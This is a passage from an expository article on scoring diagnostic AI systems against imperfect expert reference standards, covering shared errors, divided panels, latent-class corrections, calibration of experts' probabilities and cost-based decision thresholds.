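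The experiment compared the two extremes, so the contrast is larger than it would be across ordinary cases. It also shows that the same images were difficult for people and networks, but it doesn't show that they chose the same wrong diagnosis. With eight options, they could both be wrong and still give different answers. When an expert is wrong, a system is marked correct only if it gives the same wrong answer.

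In *Grayscale ultrasound radiomics for characterizing subpleural pulmonary lesions*, a model misclassified 81 of 331 lung ultrasound cases, and the consensus of six radiologists misclassified 67. Both were wrong on 40 cases, compared with the roughly 16 expected if their errors had been unrelated. These shared errors would raise the model's score if the radiologists' consensus were the reference standard. If the task had two possible answers, the model would score 79%, slightly above its actual accuracy of 76%. With the same error rates but unrelated errors, it would score only about 65%.

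### Scoring against a divided panel

These calculations assume that each case has a true answer that experts sometimes miss. Often a tester has only a panel's votes, and scores everyone against the majority label. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, propose a simple model of how well a competent expert should do in such a test. If four of the five radiologists on a panel say that a heart is enlarged, the model assumes that another radiologist will agree with a probability of 80%. That radiologist's answer is like the toss of a biased coin, so for each case:

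expected accuracy = share of the panel that voted with the majority

If a panel splits three to two on every case, an expert should score about 60%. The expert's chance of getting at least 80 right on 100 such cases is about 1 in 60,000. Someone who guesses will score about 50%, ten points less than the expert. When the panel is unanimous, the expected gap is fifty points.

Many studies of AI report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, so it is low if either of them is low. If a is the share of the panel in the majority and m is the share of cases that the majority calls positive, then under the coin-toss model:

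expected F1 = 2ma / (2ma + 1 − a)

When 90% of experts agree on each case and half of the cases are positive, an expert's expected F1 is 0.90. It falls to 0.64 if 10% of cases are positive and to 0.15 if only 1% are, while expected accuracy stays at 90%. Experts can therefore have a low F1 simply because the condition is rare.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Five radiologists read each image independently to set the reference standard, and three others were compared against it. When all five reference radiologists agreed, the other three matched them 95% of the time on average. When the five split three to two, the figure was 63%, close to the predicted 60%.

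Four models from Google and OpenAI answered the same questions. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models on two of the findings. Support devices are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Split among the five radiologists | X-rays | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
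| | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |

For support devices, Gemini 3 was 26 points behind the radiologists on the unanimous X-rays but only 5 points behind on the most divided ones. The gap narrowed because the radiologists' score fell; the model did no better on the divided X-rays than on the unanimous ones. On the three-to-two splits, the four models' average F1 was 0.76, slightly above the radiologists' 0.72. A test made up mostly of divided cases could therefore make a weak model look as good as an expert.

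The gap didn't narrow everywhere. For enlarged hearts, GPT-5.1 was 8 points behind on the unanimous X-rays and 10 points behind on the most divided ones. Gemini 3's overall F1 score for this finding was 0.66, almost the same as the radiologists' 0.68, but on the unanimous X-rays it scored 0.35 and they scored 0.70. Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few images could account for much of the difference.

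Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement when even experts score poorly. This would have exposed the models' weakness on support devices. But a unanimous panel can still be wrong, and a good result on unanimous cases is weak evidence of how a system performs on the cases where doctors most need help.

### Does a new expert follow the panel?

The coin-toss model assumes that a new expert will side with the majority as often as the panel's members did. However, five votes give only a rough estimate of how experts in general would split. If experts are evenly divided about a case, a panel of five must still produce a majority, which will include 69% of its members on average. A new expert will agree with that majority only half the time.

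A three-to-two split can also come from a fairly clear case. If 80% of radiologists would say yes, a panel of five will still split three to two about a quarter of the time. In those splits, the majority will say yes four times out of five, and a new radiologist will agree with the majority 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The 63% in the CheXpert test could therefore come from a mixture of evenly divided cases and fairly clear ones. A different mixture might not fit the model so well.

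This also means a system can beat individual experts on split cases without being lucky. In the example where 80% of radiologists would say yes, a system that always says yes will match the majority in 80% of the three-to-two splits, while an individual radiologist will match it in 68%. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that chance may explain why models sometimes outperform people on uncertain cases, but a system that has learned the most common opinion would also outperform them.

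The reason for a dissenting vote matters too. When the CheXpert panel split four to one, the other radiologists would be expected to match the majority 80% of the time. They did so 90% of the time for support devices and 73% of the time for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Perhaps a radiologist who disagrees about a pacemaker has usually overlooked it, and others are unlikely to make the same mistake, while atelectasis may leave more room for real doubt.

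CheXpert also tests the assumption more strongly than some of the paper's other data. For a set of about 200,000 mammography results, no additional doctor's reading was available, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by picking at random from the votes that had produced the reference answer. These simulated doctors necessarily agreed with the panel's answer at the same rate as the panel's own members.

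### Recovering the true accuracy

If a tester knows the expert's sensitivity and specificity, and if the system's mistakes are unrelated to the expert's, it is possible to run the first two formulas backwards. Gart and Buck published a way to do this in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published an equivalent one in 1981. In the first example, the expert said yes to 180 of 1,000 patients. The true share with the disease follows from the expert's error rates:

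p = (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 10%

The perfect system said yes to 100 patients, and the expert had said no to 10 of them. The corrected sensitivity is:

(0.90 × 100 − 10) / (180 − 0.10 × 1,000) = 80/80 = 100%

The correction recovers the true sensitivity here, but it fails for the system with 80% sensitivity that shared all of the expert's mistakes. That system answered yes for 260 patients, including 90 for whom the expert answered no. The same formula gives (0.90 × 260 − 90) / 80, which is a sensitivity of 180%. The tester can tell that this is wrong because it is impossible, but with fewer shared errors the result could be wrong and still believable.

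In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) also found in simulations that the Staquet correction was accurate when errors were unrelated and failed when they were clearly related. It could also give impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease.

They also applied it to a study of 261 patients with HIV, which compared a test of anal cells with a biopsy. Against the biopsy, the cell test had an apparent sensitivity of 65%. Earlier research had put the biopsy's sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%, and with those figures the correction raised the cell test's sensitivity to 89%. That increase depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. Without this assumption, Obradović's formula applied to the same counts gives a range of about 37% to 94%, so the study's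 data can't show whether the cell test is excellent or misses most cases.

The correction also needs an estimate of the expert's accuracy, which normally requires a better reference standard. If one exists for some of the cases, the tester could score the system against it directly on those cases. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes a correction that uses the kappa between experts to allow for unreliable interpretation. Kappa is easier to obtain than an accuracy estimate, but it doesn't detect mistakes the experts share.

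### Estimates without a known truth

Latent-class models estimate everyone's accuracy at once, treating the true answer as an unknown to be inferred from the pattern of results. Hui and Walter introduced the best-known version in 1980. It needs two tests, here the system and an expert, and two groups of patients. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which used the method to evaluate two blood tests, lists three assumptions:

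- The disease is more common in one group than in the other.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups.
- The two tests make unrelated mistakes.

The method works because the number of unknowns equals the number of facts. There are six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of patients with the disease in each group. In each group, the two tests can agree on yes, agree on no, or disagree in either of two ways. The shares of these four results must add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent figures, and two groups supply six. In each group, for example:

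share to whom both say yes = p·Se·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′)

This leaves no spare figures to check the assumptions. Allowing for shared errors would add at least one more unknown, and the data would then fit many different answers. The second assumption is also doubtful for experts, because patients in a specialist hospital may have more advanced disease than patients in a screening programme. That would make the disease easier to see and raise everyone's sensitivity.

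*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) adapts the approach to test whether an AI system's probabilities are calibrated. It uses the system's own scores to form two groups, one with more truly positive cases than the other, and treats several people's labels as the imperfect tests. A tester doesn't need two hospitals, but each person must be equally accurate in both groups. That may not hold if experts find the cases with middling scores hardest.

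With three or more tests, a model can allow for some shared errors. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares two such models. But the tester must still decide what form the shared errors take, and Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that researchers often can't tell whether the tests share errors at all, or whether they do so only for sick patients, only for healthy ones or for both.

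In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), changing how the model represented the human labels shifted the estimated agreement between AI and pathologists by about five percentage points. The researchers also simulated data in which the link between AI and human errors varied with the conditions under which people had labelled the images. Both models' comparisons between conditions were then off by more than two points, and their uncertainty intervals never contained the true value.

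Another approach estimates a system's accuracy from nothing but the agreement between experts, even if the system is better than they are. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, assumes that experts work independently, are equally accurate, find all cases equally difficult and are equally likely to make any of the possible mistakes. With N categories and experts who are right with probability c, two experts will agree with probability:

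c² + (1 − c)² / (N − 1)

In Lehner's example, four raters sort ten cases into four categories, and pairs of raters agree a third of the time. The formula then implies that each rater is right half the time. Lehner uses this figure to calculate the probability of each answer for each case, compares those probabilities with the system's answers, and estimates that the system is 73% accurate. Ten cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings* (Lehner, 2014) reports simulations with 5,000 cases and three raters who were each 60% accurate, in which the method correctly estimated that a system was 90% accurate.

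Unlike those simulated raters, real experts do not meet all of the assumptions. Pathologists found atypia much harder to identify than invasive cancer, for example. If experts tend to make the same mistakes on hard cases, they agree more often than the formula predicts, so it overestimates their accuracy. A system that makes those mistakes too will then have them counted as correct.

Resnick and colleagues conclude that no method of scoring against human labels has a sound theoretical basis when three conditions all hold: a true answer exists, nobody knows it for any of the test cases, and a mistake does equal harm whether the case was obvious or borderline. They think this combination is rare, partly because testers can often obtain the truth for some cases. Even a small random sample of cases with confirmed answers would help if it included cases on which the system and the experts agreed.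 The tester could then count the shared errors in that sample instead of assuming a number.

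## How well experts' confidence matches their accuracy

Confirmed answers also let a tester check whether experts know when they are likely to be wrong. A radiologist who is right about three images in four is more useful as a reference if they flag the readings they doubt. These flags need testing too, because many experts are much more confident than their accuracy justifies.

### Scoring stated probabilities

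To measure calibration, a researcher collects many probabilities from the same person, groups similar ones and works out how often the event happened in each group. *Probability Verification*, a tool from the US weather agency NOAA, sorts forecasts into ten bands and plots the observed frequency in each band against the band's midpoint (5%, 15% and so on). If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal.

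Suppose that an expert diagnoses 100 cases, claims to be 90% sure each time, and is right on 75. The expert is overconfident by 15 percentage points. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since a calibrated expert would get 75 or fewer right less than once in 50,000 sets of 100 cases. With only ten cases, however, a calibrated expert would be right on seven or fewer about 7% of the time, so a similar result in a small sample is weak evidence of overconfidence.

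The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Each of A's right answers costs (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong one costs 0.9² = 0.81, so:

Brier score = (75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.21

The score splits into three parts:

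Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, averaged over all cases. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged the same way. It is high when an expert separates the safe answers from the doubtful ones. Base uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, here 0.75 × 0.25. The table compares A with three other invented experts who are also right on 75 cases out of 100.

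| Expert | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every case | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.210 |
| B | 75% on every case | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.188 |
| C | 90% on 50 cases (45 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| D | 90% on 40 cases (30 right), 65% on 60 (45 right) | 0.0150 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.203 |

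B is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a strong diagnosis from a weak one. C can tell them apart and has the best score. D is overconfident by 15 points on some cases and underconfident by 10 points on the rest. These errors cancel out, so D's average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, and a researcher who compared only the averages would call D perfectly calibrated.

Brier scores from different sets of cases are hard to compare. If 5% of patients have a disease, someone who gives every patient a 5% probability will score 0.0475 without examining anyone.

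### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain since 1965, and according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, researchers have evaluated larger sets of probability forecasts in detail in this field than in any other. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. But good calibration doesn't guarantee good resolution. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found the service's rain forecasts relatively well calibrated but somewhat weak at separating wet days from dry ones.

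The way a researcher asks for a probability may also affect how well calibrated the answer is. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) studied four forecasters in Denver who averaged 26 years' experience. Two of them chose a range of temperatures that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the day's high or low, and a wider range with a 75% chance. These ranges contained the actual temperature about as often as the forecasters had said. The other two gave probabilities for fixed ranges 5°F and 9°F wide, and their probabilities were considerably too high. Only two forecasters used each format, so the difference could be due to the forecasters rather than the format.

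Physicians did much worse in a well-known 1981 study, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, reprinted 2009). Doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia. According to the popular book *Risk Intelligence*, quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, it rained almost 90% of the time when forecasters said there was a 90% chance of rain, but only about 15% of patients had pneumonia when doctors said there was a 90% chance of it. The doctors' Brier score for those patients would be 0.69, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

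Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead did find, however, that the doctors responded sensibly to how much the presence or absence of each symptom revealed about pneumonia. The doctors' probabilities may therefore have ranked the patients fairly well, and a tester who knew how often patients given each probability had pneumonia could correct the estimates.

Most people's calibration is closer to the doctors' than to the forecasters'. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the research in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1981 version, summary reposted on the blog Daily Speculations, 2023) and found that people were overconfident in most tasks, and more so in harder ones. When people gave ranges that should have contained 98% of the true values, 20% to 50% of the values fell outside.

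The link between overconfidence and difficulty is partly a result of how confidence is measured. If a question has two possible answers, nobody should be less than 50% sure of the one they chose. So when questions are so hard that experts are right only half the time, experts who misjudge their accuracy can only appear overconfident.

### Estimates before and after a test

Brodeur and colleagues compared a language model's estimates with those of 553 clinicians surveyed by Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. All the clinicians worked in primary care in the United States, and 290 were doctors in training. They estimated the probability of disease from short descriptions of patients. The table gives their median estimates, followed in brackets by the range that published evidence supports.

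| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

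Every median is above the range. To find out where the clinicians went wrong, Morgan and colleagues calculated how much each test result had changed their estimates. They converted the probabilities to odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability). A clinician who goes from 80% to 95% after a positive X-ray raises the odds from 4 to 19, a factor of about 4.8, while the evidence supports a factor of about 2.6. But most of the error on pneumonia was already there before the X-ray. Even with the larger factor, a clinician who had started from one in three would have ended at 70%, only a little above the range.

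The clinicians also misread the results of other tests. They treated a positive exercise test as multiplying the odds by 21, when the evidence supports a factor between 2 and 2.7. A negative mammogram should have cut the odds of cancer by at least three quarters, but the median clinician didn't lower the estimate at all.

The survey measures calibration only indirectly. Each clinician saw one patient per disease, and the evidence ranges came from the literature, not from following those patients. Many of the clinicians also worked in teaching hospitals, where serious disease is more common than in the scenarios. But errors this large still matter when testing a decision-support system. If the median clinician had been the reference standard for the pneumonia patient, a system's estimate of 35% would have seemed 45 points too low, although the evidence supports it.

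### Base rates and feedback

Some of the overestimation comes from neglecting base rates. Morgan and colleagues asked clinicians about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill will test positive, and so will about 50 of the other 999. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 1 in 51 chance, or 2%, of being ill. The median answer was 95%, which suggests that many clinicians mistook the specificity for the probability of disease.

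The doctors in the 1981 study, by contrast, appeared to use base rates correctly. They may have learned from their own patients how often a cough turns out to be pneumonia, whereas the survey question gave the base rate as a written figure. This would not explain their overestimates, but incomplete feedback is a plausible cause.

After every forecast, including those that gave rain little chance, forecasters see the next day whether it rained. Doctors usually learn the truth only about the patients they decide to test. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not X-ray every patient who had it. The physicians came to prefer the signs associated with pneumonia among the patients they X-rayed, even though other signs predicted it better among all patients.

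An invented example shows how this could distort a doctor's probabilities. Of 1,000 patients with a cough, a doctor X-rays the 100 who look sickest and finds pneumonia in 20. Ten of the 900 patients sent home without an X-ray also have pneumonia. The doctor sees pneumonia in 20% of the patients tested, but the rate among all 1,000 is 3%. The doctor also never learns that some people with pneumonia don't look very sick.

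In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argued on theoretical grounds that people who reason coherently should expect to be calibrated if they learn the outcome of each case before judging the next, but need not expect this without such feedback. Poor calibration therefore doesn't prove poor reasoning, and they suggested that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

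Training can improve calibration, within limits. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments (*Training for calibration*, 1980), people who received feedback on their probability estimates did most of their learning after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training. Doctors seldom get this much practice. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that medical students may learn about the accuracy of tests but lack training in probabilistic reasoning during clinical work.

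### Asking radiologists for probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz ran the best-known experiment that asks experts for probabilities while they use an AI system. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, and gave a probability for each possible finding. Probabilities record changes of mind that yes-or-no answers can miss. For example, a radiologist who goes from 20% to 40% after seeing the AI's prediction might have answered no both times.

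According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), Agarwal's team found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the team called automation neglect. The statistical model that best fitted the radiologists' answers also assumed that they treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it and their own reading came from the same image. As with shared errors, two opinions based on the same image provide less evidence than two independent ones.

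Experts also need a reason to report their real beliefs, and paying them according to their Brier score provides one. Someone who believes an answer is 75% likely to be right can expect a score of 0.1875 by saying 75%, and a worse score of 0.21 by saying 90%. If the penalty were the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, rather than the square of that difference, the same person would do best by claiming to be certain. Kovach and colleagues paid 377 people in an experiment according to a version of the squared rule. The participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their estimate. They revised it most when the AI contradicted a confident answer, and less when they had been unsure.

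Caplin and colleagues had introduced this age-guessing task to study who benefits from AI help. They measured each person's ability by their accuracy without AI, and calibration by the gap between that accuracy and their average confidence. Less able people gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, the better calibrated gained more, perhaps because they knew when to take its advice.

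Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern in the radiology experiment's data on 227 radiologists and 324 patients. Martin counted a reading as positive only if the radiologist gave a probability above 0.5, and a finding as present only if five expert radiologists' average probability was above 0.5. By this measure, average accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it.

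| Measures in the analysis | Change in the gain from AI for each standard deviation of higher accuracy | Change in the gain from AI for each standard deviation of better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.34 points | – |
| Calibration only | – | −0.01 points |
| Both | −0.69 points | +0.49 points |

Only the two effects in the last row are statistically significant. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration, so when Martin analysed either one alone, the opposite effect of the other largely hid its effect. Some of the correlation is automatic, because if two overconfident radiologists are equally confident, the more accurate one has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy and so counts as better calibrated.

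The result for calibration is fragile. The measure behind it compares averages, so it would miss an expert like D, whose errors cancel out. When Martin used another measure, which groups the probabilities into ten bands, the effect fell to 0.36 points, too small to distinguish from zero in these data. Martin is one of Caplin's co-authors and did not preregister the analysis. An earlier study by Yu and colleagues, using data from 140 of the radiologists, found that performance without AI did not consistently predict who would benefit from it.

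The 0.5 cut-off assumes that radiologists would report a finding only if they thought it at least 50% likely. A radiologist who thinks there is a 30% chance of a collapsed lung may well report it, because missing it is dangerous, but this analysis counts the reading as a "no" with 70% confidence. The accuracy figures also measure agreement with the expert panel, so a radiologist who is right when the panel is wrong will appear overconfident.

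### Whether stated numbers reflect practice

Clinicians don't normally report probabilities, so these tasks may test an unfamiliar skill. One participant told Morgan's team that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine." Morgan and colleagues cite earlier research on how primary-care practitioners reach a diagnosis, in which only 10% moved from recognising a pattern to reasoning with probabilities. Their own survey also required clinicians to give a figure before the test, which may not be how they work. A doctor who writes 80% for pneumonia may mean little more than "I would treat this". The Denver forecasters had given probabilities at work for four to eight years, so the gap between the two professions may partly reflect practice with probabilities.

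Physicians' probability estimates do have some connection with their decisions. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that physicians were more likely to diagnose pneumonia and order an X-ray when they had given pneumonia a higher probability. Most seemed to have a cut-off above which they acted as if the patient had the disease, but it differed widely between physicians.

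This suggests that the objection is stronger for some uses than others. A doctor who overstates every probability but requires a correspondingly higher one before acting will treat the same patients as a calibrated colleague. A tester who only wants to know which patients the doctor would treat can ignore the overstatement, but it matters a great deal to one who uses the doctor's probabilities as the reference standard or compares them directly with a system's.

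Researchers can also collect probabilities during real work. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* describes a study in which several people with different levels of expertise gave probabilities for the same patients. Survival is clearly defined, so the researchers could check every estimate against the outcome.

### Cooke's classical model

It may make sense to give more weight to the answers of experts who are better calibrated. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, which he called the classical model. It is designed for uncertain quantities, such as how many people an outbreak will infect. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of test questions whose answers the researcher knows. For each question, the expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle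 value that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

These values divide the possible answers into four zones. For a calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Cooke's calibration score measures how well the actual proportions fit. With N test questions, s for the actual share in each zone and p for the expected share, the researcher calculates:

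misfit = 2N × the sum over the four zones of s × ln(s/p)

The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a misfit at least this large by chance, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows results for four invented experts who each answer 20 test questions.

| True answers in each zone, from lowest to highest | Calibration score |
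|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 |

The expert with eight answers outside the range is badly overconfident, and the one with none outside is slightly underconfident. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The researcher can choose the cut-off that makes the combined answers score best on the test questions. The researcher then uses the weights to average the experts' distributions.

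The calibration score usually varies far more between experts than the information score, so it tends to have more effect on their weights. Even if the overconfident expert in the last row had twice the information score of the expert in the second row, they would get only about a fiftieth of that expert's weight. In practice, one or two experts often supply most of the final answer. The calibration score also depends on the number of test questions. With only ten questions and the same proportions in each zone, the overconfident expert would score 0.10 instead of 0.006.

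Weights chosen in this way generally do better on the test questions than an unweighted average, but this is weak evidence because the researcher used the same questions to choose the weights. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. He found no clear advantage over equal weights.

Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against his method, and the expert in the second row of the table illustrates why. Removing a question on which the truth fell inside that expert's range lowers the expert's score on the other 19 to 0.55, while removing one on which it fell outside raises the score to 0.81. The expert therefore has less influence on the questions he or she answered well than on those answered badly. Colson and Cooke later held out larger groups of questions in 33 studies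 and found that performance weights beat equal weights in most of them. Holding out more questions reduces this bias but leaves fewer for calculating the weights.

Both sides tested the weights on more questions of the same kind, which may be easier than the questions the experts are needed to answer. In diagnosis, only confirmed cases have known answers, and they are probably clearer than the rest. Overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty, and in the training experiments, better calibration on one task did not always carry over to another. The experts who get the most weight based on confirmed cases may therefore not be the best calibrated on cases that nobody could confirm.

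## What is lost when experts must answer yes or no

In most tests of decision-support systems, experts never give a probability. A radiologist marks a finding as present or absent, and a moderator marks a post as acceptable or not. The answer depends on two things the tester doesn't see: how likely the expert thinks the condition is, and how high that probability has to be before he or she says yes.

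### How costs set the threshold

A sensible threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. An expert who says yes will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of a yes is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of a no is p × C_FN. Saying yes is therefore the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

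p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) write the same rule in odds in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, their report of the radiology experiment that collected probabilities. In their model, a radiologist acts when p/(1 − p) is greater than C_FP/C_FN, and the costs can differ between radiologists.

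Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine. As *The threshold model revisited* explains, they compared the expected value of treating a patient with that of not treating, for patients with and without the disease. In their version, C_FN is what a sick patient gains from treatment and C_FP is what a healthy patient loses by it. Thresholds can therefore be very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example of each. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Clinicians usually weigh these harms and benefits intuitively, so a tester can seldom look up a figure.

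Most thresholds that people have written down are far below 50%. A threshold of t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false positives for each true positive.

| Decision | Threshold | False positives accepted per true positive |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive treatment for a healthy woman at risk of breast cancer | 1.7% | 58 |
| More extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour that may be malignant | 5% to 40% | 19 to 1.5 |
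| Moving a brain scan up the queue because it may show a tumour | 5% to 30% | 19 to 2.3 |
| Usual default for sorting cases into two classes | 50% | 1 |

The breast cancer figure comes from a US guideline cited in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025). The paper describes the 50% default as a convention without a clear principle behind it. It also notes that bowel cancer screening recommendations imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75. One careful doctor may therefore need different thresholds for two patients with the same risk.

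### Same belief, opposite answers

Suppose two experts examine a patient and both think there is a 30% chance of disease. One considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 20% and she says yes. The other considers the two errors equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he says no. A tester will record a disagreement, and if either expert supplies the reference standard, the other will be marked wrong, even though they agree on the probability of disease.

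Yes-or-no answers can also hide large disagreements. If two experts with a threshold of 20% put the risk at 25% and 95%, both say yes and the tester records perfect agreement.

The range for ovarian tumours in the table shows how large real differences between clinicians can be. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, the range came from discussions with clinicians in different countries about a single prediction model. Clinicians at the two ends of that range would choose different operations for a woman with a 20% risk of malignancy.

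Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested whether doctors behave as if they have thresholds. They surveyed 41 people, all but two of them practising physicians, about patients who might have a blood clot in the lungs. Each read three descriptions that put the probability of a clot at 50% but varied the balance of benefits and harms from treatment. Fewer participants chose to treat when the benefits were smaller relative to the harms. A tester who took their answers as opinions about whether there was a clot would have misread them, because the probability never changed.

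The survey suggests that calculating each doctor's threshold from published benefits and harms would often give the wrong figure. Although the researchers had told participants the probability above which treatment was justified, the model that best matched the participants' decisions also allowed for intuition and for how much each of them expected to regret a wrong choice.

A high rate of yes answers doesn't necessarily mean that an expert worries more about missing a disease. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of radiologists diagnosing pneumonia, estimated that they regarded a missed case as worse than a false alarm, and that this led the less skilled ones to choose lower thresholds. If the threshold is how suspicious an image has to look, this makes sense, because a radiologist who knows that he sometimes overlooks pneumonia has reason to act on weaker signs. Differences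 in skill could explain 39% of the variation in the radiologists' decisions, so a tester who attributed all of it to caution would be badly wrong.

Asking experts for both a probability and a yes or no would in principle show each expert's threshold for saying yes. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists for both as they checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. But every slider started at 0%, and about three quarters of the estimates stayed there. The researchers couldn't tell whether a radiologist was certain that a finding was absent or had not moved the slider. With more than a thousand sliders to set, many radiologists may have left some untouched.

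In the same experiment, the system's threshold may have influenced the experts' answers. The radiologists saw the AI system's confidence in each finding, and a red triangle if it was at least 60%. Among those who saw this from the start, 20% of answers were yes when the confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% were yes when it was between 60% and 65%. Some of that jump probably reflects the images themselves, because the share of yes answers also rose, from 25% to 40%, among radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output and changed only 70 of 10,560 answers afterwards. The larger jump in the first group suggests that the triangle persuaded some radiologists to say yes. If a tester later used such answers as a reference standard, the system would score better partly because its own threshold had influenced them.

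### When the better system loses

Testing systems against yes-or-no answers can also rank the worse of two systems higher. Suppose 30% of a group of similar patients have a disease. An expert with a threshold of 50% correctly judges each patient's risk to be 30%, and so answers no every time. One system reports a probability of 0% for each patient, and another reports 30%. If the tester treats the expert's answers as the truth, the first system gets the better (lower) Brier score, even though the second reports the correct risk.

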